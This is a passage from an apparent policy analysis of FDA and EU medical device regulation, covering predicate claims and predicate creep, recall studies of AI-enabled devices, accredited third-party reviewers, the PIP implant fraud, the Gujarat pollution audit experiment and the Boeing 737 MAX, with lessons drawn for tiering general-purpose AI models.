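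The FDA also follows a looser procedure at that boundary than when it reclassifies a device type. To reclassify an existing type on the basis of new information, it must publish a proposal with its evidence, hold a panel meeting and consider public comments. It issued both January guidances without asking for comments first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. The guidances aren't binding, so a later administration could withdraw them just as quickly. However, the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the decision support guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

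The FDA still has a strong position once it decides that a product is a device. It accused WHOOP of lacking premarket approval, which is a Class III requirement, although ordinary blood pressure monitors are in Class II. A new device is in Class III by default until the agency clears it, so a manufacturer selling it before then is in breach of the strictest rules.

### Changes agreed in advance

Each time a manufacturer changes a cleared device, it must decide whether the change requires a new 510(k). The change requires one if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer keeps its reasoning on file, and the FDA may not see it until an inspection.

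With AI, manufacturers have to decide more often whether a change needs a new clearance, and the decision is harder. Suppose a company retrains its lung-nodule software on new scans. The new version finds 93% of nodules, up from 90%, but only 76% of the smallest ones, down from 80%. The company could call this an improvement and release the new version without a new clearance, or conclude that it needs one.

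A predetermined change control plan settles such questions beforehand. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans. The manufacturer describes in its original submission the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The plan for the nodule software might allow retraining on scans from new machines if the new version finds at least as many nodules of every size as the old one on a fixed set of test images. The retrained version above would fail this test, so the manufacturer could not release it under the plan.

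The manufacturer thus commits to a standard before it knows which answer would suit it. But it still runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed, so the FDA approves the procedure but not each result. A plan also can't cover unforeseen changes, so the manufacturer still judges on its own whether those are significant.

### Expertise, delay and old categories

Central classification gives competitors with the same type of product the same class. The experiments with the EU AI Act suggest that this consistency is hard to get when companies classify their own products. The FDA also sees evidence from many manufacturers. By the end of 2025 it had authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices, according to its device centre's *CDRH Annual Report 2025* (2025). Because new types of device go into the highest class by default, a company can't get a low class just by building something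 the regulations don't mention.

The FDA's device centre aims to decide 95% of 510(k)s within 90 "FDA days", which exclude the time a manufacturer spends answering the agency's questions. For premarket approvals that don't go to an advisory panel, the target is 90% within 180 FDA days. For De Novo requests, it is 70% to 90% within 150 FDA days. A novel AI product can therefore wait five months for its class even when the agency is on schedule, and longer if reviewers have questions. The centre reported that it was on track to meet all these targets in 2025 but did not publish the actual times in its annual report.

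In 2025 the centre received 21,780 submissions, or about 60 a day, and it oversees more than 25,000 registered manufacturing firms. Its annual report cites "resource challenges" and the need to adapt to staffing changes. Congress has let private reviewers handle some 510(k)s, but the agency still decides De Novo requests, which create new legal categories.

Outdated device types are probably a bigger problem for AI than slow reviews. The FDA made only 43 reclassifications in 13 years, in a system with about 1,700 types, and none in 2022 or 2023. The image analyzers kept their class long after the reasons for it had gone. The types are also written for products with one fairly narrow function, while a general-purpose model might summarise a patient's history, suggest a diagnosis and chat about stress in the same conversation. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness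 Products* describes a growing lack of clarity about sensor-based wearables and AI such as wellness chatbots, which the 2026 guidance only partly addresses. Until the FDA writes a type for such products, their makers have good reason to describe them as wellness tools.

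## Predicate claims: how a new device inherits a class and a clearance

Most AI devices reach the US market through a 510(k), which compares them with an older product called the predicate. A new device is substantially equivalent to its predicate if it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FDA authorised 168 AI devices in 2024, all in Class II. Of these, 159 went through 510(k) and nine through De Novo requests.

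### Choosing and defending a predicate

Suppose a company has built software that marks possible lung nodules on CT scans. It first searches the FDA's database for devices with the same or a similar intended use, as Lockwood's *FDA new guidance for predicate devices* describes. It finds a nodule detector that the FDA has already cleared and names it as the predicate, though it may name several predicates.

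The company then argues that the two products have the same intended use. This is easy to argue if both mark nodules for a radiologist to check, and harder if the new one also gives a diagnosis. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) cites earlier critics who found that the FDA had no clear definition of intended use and let applicants interpret the term generously.

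If the new software's technology differs from the predicate's, the company must also show that the difference does not make it less safe or effective and does not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A new algorithm for finding nodules raises the same questions as the old one, such as how many nodules it misses and how often it marks healthy tissue. Software that decides which scans radiologists can skip raises a different question, because nobody would catch its mistakes. Since 1990, the FDA has been able to demand evidence on these points, including clinical studies.

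Finally, the FDA decides whether the device is equivalent to its predicate. If the agency finds that it is, the device joins the predicate's class and the company can sell it on the same terms, as the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains. If not, the device is placed in Class III by default.

The FDA seldom rejects a device for its new technology. According to the Institute of Medicine, about 15% of the 510(k)s the agency decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technological characteristics, and it found 99.5% of those devices equivalent. The 99.5% figure covers only submissions that reached a ruling, so an applicant's chances were probably somewhat lower.

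### Why the comparator affects the tier

A device with an acceptable Class II predicate goes into Class II, whereas an equally safe device without one starts in Class III. The difference matters commercially even when both end up in Class II, because the median AI device in 2024 took 151 days to clear by 510(k) and 372 days by De Novo. Companies therefore have a reason to describe a new product as a version of an old one.

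The FDA has also cleared some Class III devices by comparison with earlier ones. Between 2003 and 2007 it cleared 228 of the 342 Class III devices that manufacturers submitted by 510(k), according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of US and European studies. These devices stayed in Class III but avoided the premarket approval that the class normally requires. Congress's audit office concluded that the FDA should either reclassify such devices or require premarket approval for them.

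The predicate also sets the standard the new device must meet. Suppose one cleared detector finds 85% of nodules and another finds 93%. A new product that finds 87% is at least as good as the first and clearly worse than the second, so its maker will cite the first. The FDA can reject a predicate, but the manufacturer proposes it and writes the comparison.

### Four small steps in lung imaging

Each device the FDA clears can serve as a predicate for the next. In the invented chain below, reviewers accept a device as equivalent if it falls short of its predicate by no more than two percentage points.

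| Device | Change from its predicate | Nodules found |
|---|---|---|
| A | Starting point: a simple machine-learning program that checks scans from one brand of scanner after the radiologist has finished reading | 92% |
| B | Replaces the simple program with a deep neural network | 90% |
| C | Shows its marks while the radiologist is still reading | 88% |
| D | Accepts scans from any brand of scanner | 86% |

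Every device passes when reviewers compare it with the one before, but out of 1,000 nodules, device A misses 80 and device D misses 140. If reviewers allow a shortfall of m points at each step, a chain of n devices can lose (n − 1) × m points without any device failing.

The change in how radiologists use the software may matter more than the six points. With device A, the radiologist had already read the whole scan, so a nodule that the software missed left the patient no worse off. With C and D, the radiologist may look less carefully at areas without a mark, so a miss by the software can cause the radiologist to miss the nodule too. Nobody compared D with A, so nobody had to consider the two changes together.

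The FDA could stop such a chain by deciding that device C raises a different question, or by asking for a clinical study. The special controls for medical image analyzers also limit the decline. Where software must improve readers' performance, radiologists have to do better with it than without it, however weak its predicate was. Device D could still meet that requirement while being worse than device A.

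### Predicate creep in a surgical robot

Researchers call this accumulation of small differences predicate creep. Lefkovich and Rothenberg looked for it in the da Vinci Si, a robotic system for keyhole surgery that the FDA cleared in February 2009. They traced the chain of predicates back to 1981 and recorded each device's product code, which the FDA uses to group devices with the same intended use and technology. A new code in the chain suggests that a new use or technology entered there.

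The robot had 49 identifiable ancestors, and the family covered 15 product codes. It included freezing probes, ultrasonic cutters, ordinary keyhole instruments and a surgical sponge. Five branches of fairly simple tools led to a computer-controlled system that combined their functions. The FDA's regulatory description of the robot was "endoscope and accessories", although surgeons use it to operate as well as to see inside the body.

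Lefkovich and Rothenberg distinguish "leap" devices, which are much more complex than their predecessors, from "step" devices, which supply a missing piece of technology for a later claim. A company could seek clearance for a step device mainly to use it as a predicate. Most of the leaps they found relied on several step devices rather than on split predicates, where a company cites one device for its intended use and another for its technology. The FDA rejected split predicates in later guidelines.

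The case shows that a chain of comparisons can lead to a very different product, but not that the process hurt anyone. Lefkovich and Rothenberg say that the da Vinci had been on the market for more than 15 years without a major recall, though they list 24 recalls of the Si in the FDA's middle severity category. They relied on short public summaries, so they could not see what extra testing the FDA had requested. A new product code also sometimes reflects an administrative change.

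The evidence of harm is stronger for the DePuy ASR XL, an all-metal hip implant. According to a study that Lefkovich and Rothenberg summarise, its maker combined three features from different predicates and sold the result without a clinical trial, although only the individual features had a record of safe use. The implant shed metal particles and was later recalled.

### The predicates of AI devices

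Almarie and colleagues identified the main predicate for 155 of the 159 AI devices that the FDA cleared by 510(k) in 2024. Of those 155, 126 (81.3%) relied on a single predicate, so the typical predicate family is much simpler than the surgical robot's. The 155 devices cited 141 different main predicates, of which 91 (64.5%) were themselves AI devices.

Simple families can still change quickly. The median predicate was 2.2 years old, and at that pace a product line would go through four or five generations in a decade. The other 50 predicates did not use AI, so comparing a new device with one of them may reveal little about failures specific to machine learning, such as poor results for patients unlike those in the training data.

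Outsiders often can't measure the drift. Only 29.2% of the public summaries gave both sensitivity (the share of cases the software finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it doesn't flag). Some devices, such as software that sharpens images, have no such figures to report. But when a nodule detector's summary omits them, nobody outside the FDA and the company can tell whether the detector is better or worse than its predicate.

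*The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a review of products for intensive care, found mostly small differences between AI devices and their predicates, such as a narrower patient group or an improved algorithm. It also named three products, including BriefCase and Lung AI, whose predicates were intended for different conditions, body parts or types of image.

### What recall studies can show

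Recalls are the main evidence on whether predicate claims let unsafe devices through. They are a poor measure of whether devices were put in the wrong tier, because a manufacturing fault can trigger the recall of a correctly classified device, while a misclassified device that works well may never be recalled. Nearly all new devices that need FDA review also use the 510(k) process, so most recalls will involve 510(k) devices even if the process works perfectly.

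*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman et al., 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that the FDA judged could cause serious harm or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through the 510(k) and 21 (19%) through premarket approval. Because the study covered only recalled devices, it can't show which route produces more dangerous products. Its most useful evidence about tiers is that 13 of the 80 devices cleared through the 510(k) were in Class III and had avoided premarket approval.

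*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) supplied the missing denominators by following every device that came to market by either route from 2008 to 2017.

| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| New devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with a recall by the end of 2019 | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a recall in the most serious category | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

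About 97% of the recalled devices had come through the 510(k) route, yet a device with premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely to face a recall at any given time. Devices that need premarket approval are more dangerous and the FDA watches them more closely, so the higher rate doesn't mean that stricter review makes devices less safe. Dubin and colleagues also counted only original approvals, although a manufacturer may change an approved device dozens of times through supplements. Neither study can show how the same device would have fared by the other route.

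Gradual change is also linked to recalls under premarket approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall.

### Recalled ancestors

*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) avoided the base-rate problem by comparing 510(k) devices with each other. It used software to extract the predicates of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4% of the devices had undergone a serious or moderately serious recall. The probability of such a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than for devices whose predicates had none, but only 0.8% of the sample, or about 280 devices, was in the first group. Devices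 that cited more predicates also had a higher risk of recall, while those that cited older predicates had a slightly lower risk.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) found that devices whose predicates had the most serious type of recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one as devices with matched predicates that had not. The FDA replied that there had been fewer than 150 such recalls in five years, against more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the 510(k) pathway, according to the National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*. The FDA is right that serious recalls are rare, but its reply compares five years of recalls with every device ever cleared and doesn't explain the sixfold difference.

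The studies can't establish that a bad predicate causes a bad device. Some products, such as drug pumps, can easily hurt people when they fail, so a new device and its predicate may both be recalled for unrelated reasons. A recalled predicate is still a useful warning sign for a reviewer.

Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the ancestry of the 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. The median mesh had 33 ancestors across seven generations, and the known lines led back to six products from before 1976. Of the 74 meshes with identifiable predicates, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of three meshes that had been recalled for design or material flaws. Those three were on the market for three to five years before their recalls, long enough to become predicates for others.

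Zargar and Carr compared the devices' family trees but did not test whether the 12 meshes shared the flaws or failed more often than the other 62. A descendant can differ a great deal from its ancestor, as Pai (2021) found by comparing the wording of FDA summaries in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*. Every marketed device for delivering nitric oxide under one product code descended from a product recalled for a design flaw. Similarity between one early descendant and the devices that cited it ranged from 0.08 to 0.83, where 1 means identical wording. A low score makes an inherited flaw less likely, but it also raises the question of what the claim of equivalence was based on.

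### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of clearance. After adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Devices from publicly traded manufacturers had 5.9 times the odds of those from other manufacturers.

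The comparison between AI devices with and without published evidence provides little evidence about how another route would have performed, because nearly all of them came through the 510(k). Some companies may also have tested their devices without reporting it. Users have more chances to notice a fault in a widely sold product, which could explain part of the result for public companies. The 6.3% is lower than the 11.4% that *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* reports for other 510(k) devices, but many AI devices are too new for their faults to have surfaced.

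*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later found a weaker link between recalls and the lack of a clinical performance study. It followed 903 AI devices, 43 of which were recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjustment for other features, the estimated first-year risk for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with widely overlapping margins of error. Devices that combined software with hardware had more than four times the recall risk of software alone, which suggests that some of the unadjusted difference came from the type of product.

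However, the adjustment by Ren and colleagues may hide part of a real effect, because their model also controls for reported malfunctions. If poor testing leads to recalls, it presumably does so by letting through devices that malfunction. Together, the two studies make missing evidence a plausible risk factor, but how much it raises the risk is very uncertain.

Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa (2026), in *PROACTIVE-AI*, trained a classifier to predict recalls from a device's predicates, manufacturer and clinical evidence. Its scores distinguished recalled devices from others very well, but the data included only 59 recalled devices. The researchers had used a language model to fill in missing entries, mainly for the recalled group, so the classifier may have learned to recognise how they assembled each record. The classifier also associated having fewer predicates with more recalls, the opposite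 of what Everhart and colleagues found in a far larger sample.

### The Institute of Medicine's criticism and the replies

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, whether the 510(k) process protected patients and promoted innovation. In 2011 the Institute's committee concluded that the process could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness as long as it required only equivalence to a previously cleared device. Later claims traced back to devices on sale before 1976, which nobody had systematically assessed individually. The committee recommended that Congress replace the 510(k) process for Class II devices once the FDA had enough information to design a better one.

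The committee found no public health crisis and did not say that many devices on the market were unsafe. It thought the recall data were too poor to support confident conclusions, and it could not tell whether the 510(k) process helped or hindered innovation.

Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, replied that the process "should not be eliminated" but was open to improvement, MedCity News reported. AdvaMed, the device industry's trade association, praised some of the committee's observations but strongly disagreed with its central recommendation, according to Health Imaging's *AdvaMed maintains opposition to IOM 510(k) report*.

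Ralph Hall, a law professor who also advised a coalition of 510(k) companies, gave a fuller defence at a November 2011 hearing, recorded in the Senate HELP Committee's *Medical Devices* (2014). He argued that the FDA considers safety when it first classifies a type of device, when it writes special controls, and when a manufacturer changes the technology or intended use. It can also request clinical data and reclassify a type that proves dangerous. In his own study of recalls from 2005 to 2009, fewer than 0.5% of 510(k) submissions had led to a recall in the most serious category. Fewer than 9% of those recalls involved a possible clinical risk that was previously undiscovered, so he expected little benefit from more clinical trials.

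Hall studied serious recalls from the same five years as Zuckerman and colleagues but drew the opposite conclusion. They reported the share of recalls that came from the 510(k), while he reported the share of 510(k)s that led to a recall. Hall's figure is the better guide to how often devices go wrong, although it depends on people noticing and reporting faults. His argument about clinical trials may apply less well to AI. Lee and colleagues classified 109 of the 182 AI recalls as diagnostic or measurement errors, some of which a test on patients' data might have caught.

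The committee's case is strongest when a device has changed over several generations but still counts as the same type, because the expert panel's classification of that type may no longer fit it. The case is weaker for families of AI devices that begin with a De Novo device, because the FDA directly reviewed the safety and effectiveness of that first product. Four of the 141 main predicates in 2024 were De Novo devices, and others may have one earlier in their chain of predicates.

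### Guidance on choosing predicates

At the hearing, Senator Tom Harkin called it absurd that a manufacturer could use a device recalled for safety reasons as a predicate. Hall pointed out that the law already excludes devices that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to be in violation. But most recalls are voluntary, and many correct a device without removing it, so a recalled device can usually still serve as a predicate.

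In September 2023 the FDA proposed a partial remedy in *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023). Manufacturers should prefer predicates that:

- came through clearance with well-established testing methods
- meet or exceed expected safety and performance
- have no unresolved safety problems related to their use or design
- have had no design-related recall.

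The FDA marked the document as a draft, "not for implementation". In a later agenda, the agency put the draft on an "Under Construction List", separate from the final guidance it planned to issue. Even a final version would not bind manufacturers.

The four practices would discourage manufacturers from choosing a weak or faulty predicate, but they would not stop predicate creep. Devices A, B and C in the lung imaging chain could all satisfy them. Lefkovich and Rothenberg propose a public map of predicate relationships, which would help the FDA spot where a device differs sharply from its predecessors and ask for more evidence there. Reviewers could also compare each new device with the first in its line to catch a long run of small changes.

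### A predicate rule for AI models

If a predicate rule for general-purpose AI models worked as it does for devices, a developer would name an earlier model, argue that the new one has the same use and raises no new safety questions, and inherit the earlier model's tier and permission to release. This could save effort for a cheaper, compressed version of an existing model, or for an update that fixes a narrow fault.

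The intended-use test would rule out few predicate claims, because "general-purpose assistant" describes almost every such model. The Institute of Medicine saw a similar weakness in the 510(k) process, which does not distinguish devices cleared as general tools from those cleared for particular clinical applications.

The technology test would have a more serious problem, because capabilities can jump between versions. Suppose a strict tier begins when a model completes 50% of the tasks in a cyberattack test. The old model completes 20%, and its successor, with a similar design and somewhat more training, completes 60%. Comparing designs and stated uses would let the new model inherit the lower tier. Comparing test results would catch the jump, but only if the developer reran the test and the test covered the capability that had changed.

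A series of small gains could also defeat the rule. If reviewers treated a model as equivalent to its predecessor when it scored up to ten points higher, models scoring 20%, 28%, 36%, 44% and 52% in turn would cross the 50% threshold without any of them failing the comparison. Regulators could prevent this by checking every model against the threshold, but developers would then have to run the full set of tests on each new model, and the predicate would save them little work.

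A predicate is also more informative if it has a long record of safe use. Among the recalled AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. If faults in general-purpose models took as long to surface and a developer released a new model every four months, three successors would have inherited a model's tier before its fault was found. Developers might also cite a rival's more capable model to make their own increase in capability look smaller, although they would rarely have enough access to that model to prove equivalence.

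Two ideas from device regulation might make a predicate rule safer. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data, which would limit how long an untested claim could support others. The second idea is the predetermined change control plan. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. In 2024, 28 of the 168 newly authorised AI devices had one. Under such a plan for a general-purpose model, a developer and a regulator could agree in advance on a set of tests and a range of acceptable results. A new version would keep its tier if its results fell within that range, and would otherwise need to be classified again.

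## Accredited third parties as reviewers and classifiers

A regulator that lacks the staff to examine every file can let private reviewers examine some of them. Congress allowed this for 510(k) medical device submissions in 1997, European product law has long relied on notified bodies, and in 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on private auditors for AI. Accreditation means that a public authority has assessed a reviewer's competence and independence and can withdraw its approval. It does not determine who picks the reviewer for a given file, who pays, or who makes the final decision.

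### How the FDA uses private reviewers

According to the FDA's *510(k) Third Party Review Program* (2024), the manufacturer chooses the reviewing organisation, pays it directly and owes the FDA no fee. A specialist at the organisation compares the device with its predicate and asks the manufacturer to fix any gaps. A colleague who took no part in that work then checks it. The organisation sends the file to the FDA and recommends clearing or refusing the device. The FDA has 30 days to make the final decision, not counting time spent waiting for more information.

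A recommendation to clear a device is also a recommendation about its tier, because a device that the FDA finds equivalent joins its predicate's class. But private reviewers handle the devices whose class is least in doubt. The law excludes Class III devices from the programme, and the FDA can also exclude devices with novel technology, devices that need complex clinical data, and types with a known safety problem, such as the duodenoscopes that hospitals had trouble disinfecting. If a manufacturer has added AI to a familiar kind of device, or the reviewer doubts that the product code is right, the FDA recommends consulting the agency before the review begins.

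Several rules protect the reviewer's independence. A device maker may not own or control the reviewer, and the reviewer may not help write the submissions it reviews or promise clearance in its advertising. It should not assign a file to anyone who worked for the manufacturer in the previous 12 months. The FDA also expects reviewers to watch for forum shopping, in which a manufacturer approaches several of them to find the one most likely to give a favorable review. A manufacturer can't use third-party review for a device if its earlier 510(k) for the same device ended without clearance.

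### 233 recommendations to clear and none to refuse

From October 2022 to March 2026, private reviewers recommended clearance for every file that reached an outcome, according to the FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Reviewer said clear | Reviewer said refuse | FDA cleared | FDA found not equivalent | Withdrawn, deleted or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
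| 2023 | 77 | 0 | 64 | 4 | 9 |
| 2024 | 67 | 0 | 60 | 1 | 6 |
| 2025 | 61 | 0 | 51 | 4 | 6 |
| 2026, first half | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 233 | 0 | 203 | 9 | 21 |

The last column consists of 16 withdrawals, four deletions and one other closure. The perfect record for early 2026 will probably not last, because 15 of the 43 files from that period were still undecided, and difficult files tend to take longer.

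The absence of refusals is not luck. The FDA itself refused 9 of the 233 files, or 3.9%. If private reviewers had independently refused files at that rate, the chance of seeing no refusals would have been

(1 − 9/233)²³³ ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000.

The lack of refusals may have an innocent explanation, because reviewers are supposed to get deficiencies fixed before they send a file to the FDA. The median file spent between 52 and 81 days with the reviewer, depending on the year, and one took 544 days. A manufacturer whose device can't be fixed can stop the process, and it has little reason to pay for a negative recommendation, since an FDA refusal would put the device in Class III by default. The FDA's figures begin when a file reaches the agency, so they leave out manufacturers that gave up earlier. Strict and lenient reviewers could therefore both show no refusals.

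The FDA did not clear 30 of the 233 devices (13%). Some of those files may have failed for reasons unrelated to the device, because the agency deletes a file if the reviewer leaves a question about eligibility unresolved for 180 days. Nine refusals are harder to explain this way, because in each the FDA concluded that the device was not equivalent to its predicate after a private reviewer had concluded that it was. The agency has committed to ending routine re-review of private reviewers' work. If it had accepted all 233 recommendations, those nine devices could have gone on sale.

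Files that go straight to the FDA offer a rough comparison. The agency cleared 90% of the 13,199 submissions for Class I and II devices that it reviewed in fiscal years 2003 to 2007, according to a 2009 report by Congress's audit office. The other 10% included withdrawals, so the agency refused fewer than 10%. The clearance rate for files that private reviewers had already checked and corrected was 87%. The two figures are some 20 years apart and cover different devices, so the small gap means little. Still, it is surprising that a full private review did not produce a visibly higher clearance rate.

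Two firms, Regulatory Technology Services and Third Party Review Group, handled 226 of the 233 files. The FDA cleared 88% of the first firm's files and 86% of the second's, so neither seems much more lenient than the other. With only two busy reviewers, manufacturers have little chance to seek out a lenient one, but the FDA would lose nearly all of the programme's capacity if it had to remove both. It can withdraw accreditation from a reviewer that breaks the rules or endangers public health, and the FDA's *510(k) Third Party Performance Metrics and Accreditation Status* lists one withdrawal, that of Accelerated Device Approval Services in August 2021.

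The programme saves the FDA little work. It produced 61 decisions in fiscal 2025, when the agency's device centre received 21,780 submissions of all kinds. The median file took 116 days from reaching the third-party reviewer to the FDA's decision, including 28 days at the FDA.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, makers of diagnostic tests sent the FDA so many requests for emergency authorisation that it contracted an outside organisation to review more than 100 of them. The FDA chose the reviewer and could decide which requests to send it, so the reviewer did not depend on test makers for work. The guidance keeps this arrangement for future emergencies, but manufacturers still choose the firms that do ordinary 510(k) reviews.

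### European notified bodies and the PIP implants

A European notified body normally makes the final decision on whether a manufacturer can sell a device, because no regulator countersigns the certificate it issues. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, as in the FDA's programme. The notified body must also check the device's class when it accepts an application. Under the Medical Device Regulation, any dispute with the manufacturer over the class goes to the national authority where the manufacturer is based. This provides a check on the choice between class IIa and IIb, but no notified body reviews a device that the manufacturer wrongly places in ordinary class I.

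The best-known failure of a notified body involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants. The notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand, according to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). It never inspected PIP's business records, which might have shown what silicone the company was buying. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

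The EU moved all breast implants up to class III in 2003, while the fraud was under way, so the implants were not in too low a tier. The stricter class required a notified body to examine the product's design file, but PIP's file described the approved gel. A higher tier adds protection only if the extra checks can detect the problem, and detecting this fraud required testing an implant or reading the invoices.

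The Court of Justice held that the law did not impose a general duty on notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records. They had to act only once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The EU had already begun to tighten the rules in 2013, when the European Commission introduced closer supervision of notified bodies and recommended unannounced audits. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation made such audits compulsory at least once every five years. It also required every notified body to apply for designation again, with teams from the Commission and other member states joining the national authority in the assessment. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. A manufacturer can't apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and must tell any new body if it withdrew an application elsewhere.

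Under these reforms, manufacturers still chose and paid their reviewers. The reforms also reduced review capacity, because designation was slow and some bodies did not seek it. In 2023 the EU gave makers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates, partly because there were too few notified bodies to review all the devices in time.

AI work will add to the load of bodies that already review products such as medical devices. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, these bodies can apply once for designation under both the product law and the AI Act, where the product law provides for a joint procedure. Their temporary power to assess high-risk AI without an AI Act designation ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect. That power helps manufacturers that want an early assessment, but the bodies will need designation to continue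 this work after it ends.

An assessment body's designation will cover only certain kinds of AI. A new list of codes separates AI in regulated products from biometric systems, and further codes describe the underlying technology. A body that knows infusion pumps well won't automatically be able to assess a neural network inside one. Where the European Commission's AI Office supervises a product that needs outside assessment, the Commission will be responsible for that assessment before the product is sold.

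### The Gujarat experiment

PIP and the FDA's figures don't show how much of the trouble comes from reviewers depending on firms for their fees. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested this directly in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain industrial plants to have an annual pollution audit. Each plant hired and directly paid an auditor approved by the regulator. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the regulator.

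The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers made these changes together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers revisited a random 20% of the readings and measured the pollution again.
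- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched the engineers' measurements.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors wrote down whatever number would pass. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both arrangements during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

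Duflo and colleagues found that the plants also reduced their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Polluting less became worthwhile once a plant could no longer count on a favourable report. In 2015 the state regulator adopted random assignment more widely.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. With random assignment but no back-checks, auditors might have cut costs and worked carelessly. If they had faced back-checks without central payment, they might have weighed a small risk of exposure against the near-certain loss of a client.

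The result also comes from an unusually favourable setting for back-checks, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney and get nearly the same number. An AI risk tier often depends on judgement, and people who classified hard cases under a draft of the EU AI Act agreed barely more than they would have by chance. If a second reviewer disagrees about one of those cases, the first may still have been honest. Back-checks should work better for the facts used to decide the tier, such as whether a hiring tool produces a score for each applicant, how much compute a developer used, or whether a test result can be reproduced.

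### The Boeing 737 MAX

US aviation law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check designs on the agency's behalf. The company pays them, but they are supposed to act as the regulator would. Boeing had a unit of these employees when it developed the 737 MAX.

The aircraft had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. Aviation engineers sort failures into categories by their likely consequences, and the category determines how rare the failure must be. A "major" failure may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one about once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one about once in a billion. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS during normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds.

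That category worked like a risk tier. Indonesian accident investigators found that, because the failure was rated only "major", Boeing did not have to analyze in detail how individual faults could cause it. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On each of two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor set it off repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

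Boeing had information showing that the decision was wrong. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to represent the FAA knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

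During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. The original rating made the software look unimportant, which gave them less reason to ask about later versions. An AI developer could cause the same problem by rating a model as low-risk early on and then expanding what it can do.

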